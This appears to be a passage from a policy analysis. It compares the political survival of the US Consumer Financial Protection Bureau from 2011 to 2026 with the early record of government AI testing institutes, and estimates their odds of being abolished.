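In May 2011, two months before the bureau opened, 44 Republican senators told Obama that they would not confirm anyone to run it unless he agreed to changes. They wanted a board instead of a director, annual funding from Congress, and a bigger role for bank regulators in checking its rules. Forty-one senators were enough to block a nominee. Without a director, the bureau could use the powers it had inherited over banks but not its new ones over payday lenders and other companies outside banking.

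Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, to lead the bureau. In December 2011 a motion to end debate on him won 53 of the 60 votes it needed. Obama then appointed him during a Senate recess, and a year later an appeals court cast doubt on the legality of such appointments. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, by 66 votes to 34, after Democrats threatened to end the minority's power to block such nominees.

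A dozen Republicans voted for Cordray, but they did so as part of a deal to preserve the Senate's rules, so their votes are weak evidence of support for the bureau. The coalition that created the bureau did most of the defending, which it could do because it still held the presidency and the Senate. Few people had yet gained anything from the bureau. It announced its first enforcement case in July 2012, when Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to two million credit card customers.

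### Why a Republican Congress left it open

Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress in January 2017, six and a half years after the founding law and four and a half after the Capital One refunds. In June the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act by 233 votes to 186, with no Democrats in favor. The bill would have let the president fire the director at will, given Congress control of the bureau's funding, and taken away the bureau's power to examine companies and to act against unfair practices. The Senate never voted on it.

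Republicans had 52 senators in 2017, and the bill needed 60 votes. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules keep out provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, such as a change in what a regulator may examine. A cut in the bureau's funding could have qualified, as it did in 2025. Republicans used their 2017 budget bills for health insurance and taxes instead, so the 60-vote rule is only part of the explanation.

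The bureau's opponents also cared less about abolishing it once Trump could choose its director. Most of the financial industry was asking for a five-member board and lighter rules, and lenders had already paid for the systems they needed to follow the bureau's mortgage rules. In 2018 Congress passed a law, with 67 votes in the Senate, that loosened regulation of small and midsize banks. Its Republican sponsors evidently valued relief for banks more than a fight over the bureau, because they left the bureau's structure alone to get the Democratic votes they needed.

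The bureau's rules had less protection than the bureau itself. In July 2017 it banned contract clauses that stop customers from joining together to sue a bank. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority, and in October the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel this one, with Vice President Pence breaking the tie. Two Republicans, Lindsey Graham and John Kennedy, voted to keep the rule. The bureau's allies had 50 Senate votes, which was enough to block abolition but one too few to save the rule. The comparison is imperfect because canceling a single rule is less drastic than abolishing an agency.

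Cordray resigned in November 2017 and named an aide, Leandra English, as deputy director so that she would take over. Trump instead appointed his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, who had called the bureau a joke, to lead it. English sued, lost the first ruling, and dropped the case the following summer. A small New York credit union also sued, but a judge dismissed its case because it could not show that the appointment had harmed it.

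Mulvaney quickly found a weakness in the bureau's funding design. In January 2018 he requested no money from the Federal Reserve and ran the bureau for a quarter on its $177 million reserve. He also froze hiring and dismissed the members of its consumer advisory board. But he kept most of the staff, so Rohit Chopra, who became director after President Biden took office in 2021, could use them to resume aggressive enforcement.

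### The Supreme Court cases of 2020 and 2024

Seila Law, a California firm that sold debt relief services, refused to hand over documents to the bureau, arguing that it was unconstitutional for the bureau to have a director whom the president could not fire at will. The Trump administration and the bureau's own leaders agreed with the firm, so the Supreme Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to defend the bureau's structure. The Democratic-controlled House also sent lawyers to defend it.

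In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the president must be able to remove the director at will. It also ruled, 7 to 2, that the rest of the law could stand without the limit on removal. Biden used the ruling to replace the director on his first day, and Trump used it four years later.

In the second case, a payday lenders' trade association argued that the Constitution requires Congress to vote regularly on an agency's funding, and in 2022 an appeals court agreed. The ruling threatened the bureau's past rules as well as its future, because the bureau had used the disputed funding to write all of its rules.

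Mortgage bankers, home builders and real estate agents then warned the Supreme Court that the housing market could seize up if those rules were struck down. One of those rules protects a lender from certain lawsuits if a loan meets set standards, and lenders had made loans for years relying on it. The groups took no side on whether the funding was constitutional. Like the power companies that defended the mercury limits, they were protecting rules they had already paid to follow, about ten years after the bureau wrote them. More than 20 mostly Democratic states supported the bureau, and a similar number of Republican states opposed it. In May 2024 the Court upheld the funding 7 to 2, in an opinion by Clarence Thomas, one of its most conservative members.

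### Stop-work orders and layoffs

Trump dismissed Chopra soon after returning to office. The bureau's inspector general compiled a timeline of what followed in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026).

On February 3, 2025, the Treasury secretary, who was the bureau's acting director, ordered staff to stop enforcement work. Four days later Trump replaced him with Russell Vought, his budget director. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, sued on February 9. The next day Vought ordered staff to stop all work. Over that two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equal to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period.

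The bureau also dismissed 182 employees who were on probation or fixed terms, and it moved to cancel almost all of its 525 contracts. On February 11 it sent a termination notice to the contractor that ran its complaint call center. The law requires the bureau to handle complaints, and the bureau withdrew the notice the next day. Another notice, to the contractor for the complaint database, kept complaints from reaching companies for more than two weeks.

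Consumer groups and the NAACP joined the union's lawsuit, as did a terminally ill pastor who had been counting on the bureau's help with her student loans. On March 28 Judge Amy Berman Jackson granted the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, which required the bureau to reinstate the dismissed employees, keep its data, and stop the mass layoffs and contract cancellations until the case was decided.

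The injunction's fate then depended on which appeals judges heard the case:

- **April 11, 2025:** A panel allowed layoffs if the bureau first made a "particularized assessment" that the employees were not needed for work the law requires.
- **April 17:** The bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its roughly 1,620 employees. Jackson suspended the notices the next day, and the panel restored the ban on layoffs later that month.
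- **August 15:** A panel overturned the injunction but delayed the effect of its ruling so that the union could appeal.
- **December 17:** The full appeals court canceled the August ruling and agreed to hear the case itself.

In March 2026 the administration offered a smaller plan that would leave 556 employees and asked to carry it out immediately. On June 19 the appeals court refused. It sent the case back to Jackson to consider the new plan but declined to give her the 45-day deadline the Justice Department wanted, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

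Reuters described the proposed staff cut as about two-thirds, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half, because the two figures use different starting points. The plan would have removed 618 of the 1,174 people then left, or 53 percent, bringing the total cut since January 2025 to about 67 percent.

Three weeks later the union and the bureau agreed to pause the case, and Jackson approved the agreement. *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026) reported that the agreement put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a director. If nobody is confirmed by January 3, 2027, the pause expires the next day.

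### The attempt to cut off the money

The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 lowered the cap in the bureau's funding formula from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Senate Republicans had first tried to set the cap at zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, advised that this did not belong in a budget bill.

Based on the old formula's figures, the new cap is about $445 million a year. The bureau spent $549.6 million in the 13 months to January 2026, or about $507 million a year, even though its employees did very little for part of that time. A future director who wanted to revive the bureau could rehire people, but only as many as the cap allows. Raising the cap would require another law, so it may be the most lasting damage of the period.

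Vought also tried to do without the Fed's money entirely. The founding law requires the Fed to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion in 2025 that this meant the Fed's profits rather than all the money it took in. The Fed had been running at a loss, so by their reading it had nothing to give. Vought adopted that reading, stopped asking the Fed for money, and asked Congress instead, with no assurance that it would pay.

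Three judges rejected this:

1. On December 30, 2025, Jackson ruled in the union's case that going along with the theory "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau", as quoted in OPB's *Judge orders Trump administration to continue to seek funding for the CFPB* (2025). Vought then requested $145 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026).
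2. On March 13, 2026, Judge Edward Davila in California ruled for Rise Economy and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which press banks to lend in poorer neighborhoods. He found that Congress "intended to create a steady stream of funding", in words quoted by Constitutional Accountability Center's *Rise Economy v. Vought*. The administration decided to appeal.
3. In September 2026 another federal judge held that the attempt was both unlawful and unconstitutional, as Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, reported. The ruling probably came in a suit that 21 states and the District of Columbia had filed the previous December.

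### What was left by December 2026

Although the injunction stopped layoffs, the bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40 percent of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026, according to a later GAO report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026. The bureau also closed 83 percent of its open examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 in earlier years.

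The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024. It scheduled 64 for 2026, and its examiners must begin each of these by reading the company a "humility pledge".

By the summer of 2026, the administration had begun using the agency it could not close. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026) describes how the bureau leased new offices, called staff back, examined more of the small lenders that serve low-income communities, and issued a rule that made it harder for immigrants to get loans. A spokesperson for the bureau said that Vought was bringing it back within the law.

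Vought's time as acting director expired on August 1, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over. Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who had been the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term, as permanent director. The Senate Banking Committee approved his nomination 13 to 11 on party lines, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had not yet voted on it as of early December.

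### Who gained enough to defend it

People who got money back are the largest group. The Constitutional Accountability Center says the bureau has returned more than $21 billion to consumers. The bureau's own counts include canceled debts and cover about 200 million accounts, so the average benefit is around $100. Most people received it once, perhaps years after the offense, and had no reason to expect more. They resemble the companies that won a single Advanced Technology Program grant, but each had far less at stake.

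Refunds that never arrive are even harder to notice, because hardly anyone can know that they would have been paid. The cases and settlements the bureau abandoned may have cost consumers as much as $3 billion, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

People who filed complaints at least know that the bureau exists, and it received about three million complaints in 2024. GAO found that complaints about credit reporting had risen by more than 4,200 percent over the period it examined. But credit bureaus say that credit repair companies file many of these in bulk, so there are fewer potential defenders than complaints. Most people who complained also had no personal reason to protest the stop-work orders, because the law requires the bureau to keep taking complaints and people continued to file them.

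Surveys commissioned by the bureau's supporters have repeatedly found that large majorities favor it, including most Republicans. The pollsters usually have to describe the bureau first, because many voters have no opinion of it. This is the same kind of approval that 80 percent of voters gave the imaginary Dam Inspection Office, and there is little sign that it changed votes in Congress. When Congress canceled the bureau's limit on overdraft fees in the spring of 2025, Josh Hawley was the only Republican senator who voted against the repeal.

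Advocacy groups did much more. Nearly all were older than the bureau, and some had belonged to the coalition that created it, but they had since come to rely on it in their work. Legal aid lawyers sent clients to its complaint system, and reinvestment groups used the lending data it collected. Several advocacy groups were ready to sue within days of the first orders.

**State attorneys general** lost a federal partner when the bureau, according to GAO, pulled out of joint enforcement cases with states and stopped taking part in multistate examinations. This gave every state a practical reason to object, but the states that sued over the funding had Democratic attorneys general, and many Republican states had asked the Supreme Court to rule against the bureau in 2023. Party is therefore a better explanation of who sued than practical need. States also had trouble showing harm. In March 2025,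 19 states and the District of Columbia won an order to reinstate probationary staff at many agencies, including the bureau, but an appeals court threw it out because the firings had not injured the states in a way that let them sue.

The bureau's staff, who had the most to lose, were the first to sue, through their union. Like the unions' suit over USAID, this suit is little evidence of support outside the government. But it shows how useful a union can be to an agency whose leaders want to close it, because the bureau's own lawyers opposed the suit.

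The industry was divided and mostly wanted a weaker bureau. A credit union trade group contacted the administration several times about Vought's refusal to request funds, according to America's Credit Unions' *Court rules against administration's attempt to withhold CFPB funding*. The group worried, among other things, that a bureau short of money would rush a complicated rule on customers' financial data. In December 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged senators to confirm Johnson quickly. Its *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) praised his commitment to "clear rules of the road" and called for structural reform. Business groups took much the same position on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1981.

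In Congress, the bureau's active defenders still came from the party that created it. All five members who asked GAO for its January 2026 report were Democrats, and Elizabeth Warren, by then a senator, was listed first.

### Defenders or the statute

The bureau's defenders moved quickly. If nobody had sued in February 2025, the bureau could have sent out its first round of layoff notices that month and canceled its contracts before a judge reviewed them. To enforce the law against an agency's closure, someone has to sue, pay lawyers for a year or more, and convince a judge that the closure would cause them real harm. That last requirement, called standing, is a rough test of whether an outsider has come to depend on the agency. A New York credit union failed it in 2018, but reinvestment groups in California passed it in 2026, when the bureau was 15.

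Mulvaney's attack, however, changed who ran the bureau and hurt outsiders only indirectly, while Vought tried to shut it down. The same groups might have won in 2018 if Mulvaney had gone as far.

A comparison with the Department of Education suggests that the statute helped protect the bureau. Similar plaintiffs sued to protect the department, but the Supreme Court let the layoffs there go ahead. The bureau's defenders had stronger legal provisions to rely on. Dodd-Frank gives the bureau its own source of money and requires it to run a complaint unit and offices for service members and older Americans. These provisions were as strong when the bureau opened as they were in 2025, so a union with a good lawyer could have used them when it was two years old. The plaintiffs were also lucky in which judges heard the case, since one panel had overturned the injunction before the full court stepped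 in.

The statute explains what survived better than the political strength of the bureau's defenders does. The complaint call center, which the law requires, was back after one day. The law also requires the bureau to examine and sue companies, but the inspector general notes that it sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. That work fell furthest, and no court ordered the bureau to restore it to its old level. A politically strong constituency would have tried to protect the enforcement cases, because they produced the refunds. In 2025 and 2026 the bureau's defenders could get a judge to enforce the 2010 law, but they could not persuade Congress to leave the funding cap unchanged.

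## AI institutes and offices created since 2023 and their record so far

In November 2023 the American and British governments each set up an institute to test the most capable AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The European Union followed in early 2024 with an office that also enforces its AI law, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea opened their own testing institutes. The American institute was 14 months old when its opponents first held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, compared with six and a half years for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

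| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Powers | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI center | November 2023 | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Small | Tests models that developers agree to share | Renamed in 2025 and 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023, from an earlier taskforce | Ministers' decision, no statute | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models that developers agree to share | Renamed in February 2025 |
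| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission decision, with duties under the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | About 125 in 2025 | Can demand information from developers and fine them | Commission proposed more duties in November 2025 |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Government money through a state research institute | About 30 planned | Research and testing | Gained a legal basis after it opened |

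### The American institute and the change of president

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The order assigned AI testing work to the department but did not name an institute, so creating one was the department's own decision, although MeriTalk, a trade site on government technology, credits the order with creating it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open.

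The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had also run the Advanced Technology Program and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the two industry programs created by the 1988 trade law. The institute had no power over developers. More than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits joined a consortium to work with it, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. It had organized partners within a year, but few of them depended on it for money or for anything they could not get elsewhere.

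Supporters tried to establish the institute in law before power could change hands. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024, and that October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass one by the end of the year. Neither full chamber voted on a bill. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had sponsored the House bill, told a hearing, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

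The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. News outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss probationary employees, and the institute had many of them because it had only just hired its staff.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulations had been "used under the guise of national security," according to ExecutiveGov (2025). The department's announcement, which Texas Border Business appears to have reposted, kept the center inside NIST, where it would continue to evaluate models, partly with the intelligence agencies. The announcement also assigned the center to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This meant arguing against the rules of some governments whose safety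 institutes belonged to the network the center had earlier helped build.

### The bill to put it into law

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would establish the center by statute, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would also certify the outside auditors those developers would have to hire.

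The draft would also have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis on the AI news site Transformer, says this provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The draft's sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately instead.

The part on the center became the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte introduced on June 18 with cosponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0. The text as introduced, House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains these terms:

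- The commerce secretary must set up the center inside NIST and appoint its director, who has no fixed term.
- Developers share models by voluntary agreement, and no American government may use the information they provide to regulate them.
- The center has no power to make or enforce rules.
- The director may publish test results but does not have to.
- The secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay limits.
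- The law expires five years after it takes effect.

The bill's main protection is that a commerce secretary could no longer close the center alone. The bill would not have prevented most of what happened to the center in 2026, because the secretary could still dismiss the director and the director could still withhold every report. The expiry date threatens the center less than it would most agencies, since the center has already operated without a statute and could do so again, though it would then depend once more on whoever ran the department.

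The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in its annual budget laws. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that a procedural rule had prevented a larger increase.

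The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a larger budget for the center. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said it should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed, but he didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on technical experts. Meanwhile, the committee gave the center more work, including standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

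The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-November 2026, when the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the committee vote. It was one of several AI bills stuck at the same stage. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again, as they did after 2024.

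### Lost directors, unpublished tests and the White House

The center lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, after four days. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote to Lutnick that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer (Khanna (2026)). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews (*美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026)). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

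By late June there were reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about them on June 26, the day after the unanimous committee vote. Budd (2026) connected the reports to a June 2 executive order that instructed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency on AI security. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of AI (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Budd wanted the center to resume publishing because he thought its research helped American companies compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

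Khanna's August letter raised the narrower problem that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though an administration competing with China might have been expected to publicize them.

Budd addressed his letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, although the center belonged to the Commerce Department. A later report suggests he chose the right people. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October report by The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in April to help manage the center. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce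 Department.

By then the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Khanna was still using the old one in mid-August. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that, in between, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." The second renaming probably followed from that order and, if so, had little to do with the center itself. The House bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

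In November the Associated Press found that the center had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center's budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

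Some of these changes seem to have weakened the center, but the administration kept it open when it could have closed it without asking Congress. Reuters reported in October that the center still had a role in the administration's plans for testing advanced models before release. The White House seems to have wanted to control the center's expertise and make less of its work public. Little may have changed for companies that want a government expert to look at their models, but outside researchers who relied on the published tests have lost most of what they got from the center.

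### Dead or alive under the counting rules

The center survived 2025 under Lewis's rule, which counts an agency as dead only if its name, location and functions all change. Its name changed, but its location did not, and its functions changed only in part. It also survived under Kaufman's rule because it kept its organizational boundaries. Only Greasley and Hanretty's rule counts a new name as a death. Under that rule, the institute died at 19 months and its successor at about 15 months.

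Moving three senior officials to the White House would make it less clear whether the center had survived. Under Lewis's rule, it would have survived if the rest of the staff stayed at NIST and kept testing models. Kaufman's rule would be harder to apply, because the organization's boundary would no longer be obvious if its leaders and testers worked in different buildings for different bosses.

The American survival studies would probably have missed all of this, because a small unit within a department's institute is unlikely to have had its own entry in the directory that Carpenter and Lewis used.

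### Who spoke up for the American center

The table lists the threats to the center, those who publicly objected or tried to help, and what they did besides making statements and signing letters. A dash means no such action is on record.

| Date | Threat | Who spoke up | Action beyond words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | New president due, no statute | Over 60 companies, universities and nonprofits; legislators of both parties | Legislators got bills through committee | No floor vote |
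| Early 2025 | Revoked order, possible layoffs | Obernolte | Prepared a new bill | Center renamed but kept |
| April 2026 | Director removed | Khanna, in August | – | Second director lasted three months |
| June 2026 | Low budget | Obernolte, Babin, OpenAI | Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment and withdrew it | Bill authorizes $20 million |
| June 2026 | Halt to publishing | Budd, Khanna | – | Still halted in November |
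| July 2026 | Director resigned | Khanna | – | Acting director |
| October 2026 | Senior officials to move to the White House | Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists | – | Staff informally reporting to the White House |

Legislators took nearly every action on this list that required more than a letter or an interview. The 29 to 0 committee vote on the center, which Biden's administration had founded, is weak evidence of a protective constituency. The Trump administration had already adopted the center and given it work, so Republicans were not breaking with their party by supporting it. The vote also committed no money. Budd's letter is slightly stronger evidence because he was questioning officials of a president from his own party, but it was much less politically risky than a vote against the president would have been.

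Obernolte has been the center's most persistent ally. He supported it before Trump took office, so he counts among its original supporters even though he is not in the party that founded it. That has probably helped, because a bill from a Republican who had backed the institute under Biden was easier for both sides to accept than one from a Democrat defending Biden's record.

AI developers have the most to gain from the center and have the money to do much more for it. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, the AP reported. The center also depends on developers to let it test their models, because it can't require them to. But a company may want a federal testing center because it prefers voluntary tests to binding rules from fifty states. NetChoice, a tech industry lobby, supported the Great American AI Act in general but objected to its "aggressive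 auditing regime," according to ArcaMax. Business groups took a similar position on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1981.

No other agency seems to have publicly defended the center, and some could take over parts of its work. The executive order that Budd mentioned gave AI security tasks to three other agencies, each with far more money and staff than the center.

Nobody filed lawsuits for the AI center like those that kept the consumer finance bureau open. Unlike the bureau, the center has no duties set by Congress that require it to test models or publish reports, so a researcher who wanted those reports back would have very little legal basis to sue. That would remain true for unpublished tests even if the 2026 bill passed, because the bill lets the director decide whether to publish them.

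### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Labour won the election of July 2024, when the institute was eight months old. The new government soon canceled £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute.

In February 2025 Labour renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute stayed in the same department with the same leaders, so it counts as terminated only under Greasley and Hanretty's rule. The change came almost four months before the American institute was renamed. In the British case, the governing party had already decided to keep the institute before renaming it.

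Support for the institute is hard to judge because nobody has yet tried to close it. Labour had promised a bill with binding rules for the most powerful models, and in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would also make the institute more independent by moving it out of his department. Ministers then postponed the bill. Researchers and campaigners complained about the delay, but no law followed.

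Unlike the American center, the institute has money to give away. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the partners. Universities that receive grants have a reason to want the institute to continue, at least until their grants end.

### The European and Korean offices

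The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which took effect that August, gave the Commission duties that the office carries out. The office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Act also lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power that was due to start in August 2026. The Commission could reorganize the office on its own, but removing the office's duties would require the European Parliament and the member states to change the law.

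Opponents have therefore targeted the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the Act. The Commission refused. That November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months, but also giving the AI Office more systems to supervise. More than 120 civil society groups and unions signed a statement against the wider package of changes. They were defending people's rights under the Act more than they were defending the office.

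Companies have started to invest in complying with the office's rules. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the Act, while Meta refused. Mistral signed in the same month its chief executive asked for the pause. But AI developers have not yet spent anything close to what American power companies spent on meeting the mercury limits.

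South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute. Within a month the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, and less than two weeks later it passed the AI Basic Act with support from both main parties. The opposition won the presidency in June 2025, when the institute was six months old, and kept the institute open. The Act took effect in January 2026. It names the institute but provides only that the science minister "may" operate one, so a minister could close it without changing the law.

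## How long an AI body would need to gain defenders

South Korea's science minister and the American commerce secretary can each close their country's AI institute without a vote in the legislature. Neither has tried. If one did, the institute would need outside groups with something to lose, and the record of older agencies suggests a pessimistic forecast:

1. An agency is most likely to end between about its second and tenth year.
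2. A hostile turnover usually comes within that time.
3. Defenders form only after organized groups receive something they value.
4. Today's AI bodies deliver mainly to a few developers, government agencies and researchers.
5. They will therefore meet the next hostile turnover with few defenders.

### Testing the forecast

Agencies are more likely to be abolished in their early years than in later ones. At the average rate of abolition in Carpenter and Lewis's data, though, about 69 percent would still last ten years.

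Changes of power are easier to forecast. Every federal agency founded between 1953 and 2024 that lasted at least 12 years came under a president of the other party within that time, and nearly always within eight years. Changes of power in both the presidency and Congress have also become more common. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, the president came from a different party than the founding president in 47 percent of the yearly observations, but the House had changed party in only 23 percent, because Democrats held it from 1955 to 1995. Since 1993, every new president has taken office with their own party in control of both chambers.

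But a new party in power is not always hostile to the agencies it inherits. Labour kept the British institute, and the Trump administration kept the American one. AI testing does not yet divide the parties the way consumer finance does, so an AI body could go through several changes of government before facing one that wants to abolish it.

An agency can also gain defenders before it has given them much. More than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to protect the American institute when it was 11 months old and had given most of them very little. But they only signed a letter, which takes little effort. Nearly all the groups that spent money or went to court to defend older agencies had a job, an income or a working routine at stake.

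By Olson's reasoning, a dozen AI developers should organize far more easily than millions of parents, so having few users is not in itself a weakness. But each developer would lose little if it lost the government's tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they choose. A developer could buy other tests to replace the government's, although private testers may find it hard to match what intelligence agencies know about weapons and hacking.

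So the AI bodies will probably have few defenders at the next change of power, but it is much less certain that they will need any.

### A body founded in November 2023

The US AI center will be five years and two months old when the next president takes office in January 2029. It will then be just past the early peak in Carpenter and Lewis's year-by-year estimates of the odds that an agency ends. In an agency's sixth year, those odds were about 1.5 times the odds for an agency older than 20 years. These estimates are rough, and the center's legal basis matters more.

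The Commerce Department created the center by its own decision. Carpenter and Lewis compared both departmental orders and statutes with executive orders, so the two coefficients can be subtracted:

risk under a departmental order ÷ risk under a statute = e^(−0.38 − (−1.04)) = e^0.66 ≈ 1.9

Their other models also give a ratio of about two to one. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the uncertainty range for this ratio is 1.1 to 3.4. The true range is probably narrower because both estimates use the same comparison group.

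Suppose a body with a statute would face a 2 percent risk of ending each year while its founders' party held the presidency and Congress. The table shows the chance that it would end between January 2029 and January 2033. These figures leave out the higher risk that Carpenter and Lewis found under Republican presidents.

| Who holds power | Created by statute | Created by departmental order |
|---|---|---|
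| Founders' party holds the presidency and Congress | 8% | 15% |
| Opponents hold both, but already held the House at the founding | 12% | 23% |
| Opponents hold both, after the founders had held both | 25% | 44% |

If Republicans won in 2028, the US center would fall in the middle row at worst, because they already controlled the House in November 2023. The bottom row would apply to a body that one party founded while it held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

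Party poorly predicts who will oppose the center. Carpenter and Lewis's coding would count a Democratic president in 2029 as friendly because President Biden's administration founded the center. But by then Trump's officials will have run it for four years, and a Democrat might prefer to replace it.

The percentages come from agencies that existed between 1946 and 1997, and they are a poor guide to the center's prospects. Many of the endings were reorganizations. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, which was created in 1973 and absorbed a year later by an Economic Policy Board. If the center ended that way, its testing might continue elsewhere. The data also leave out most units as small as the center, and they don't show when an agency survives in name but loses the capacity to do its work.

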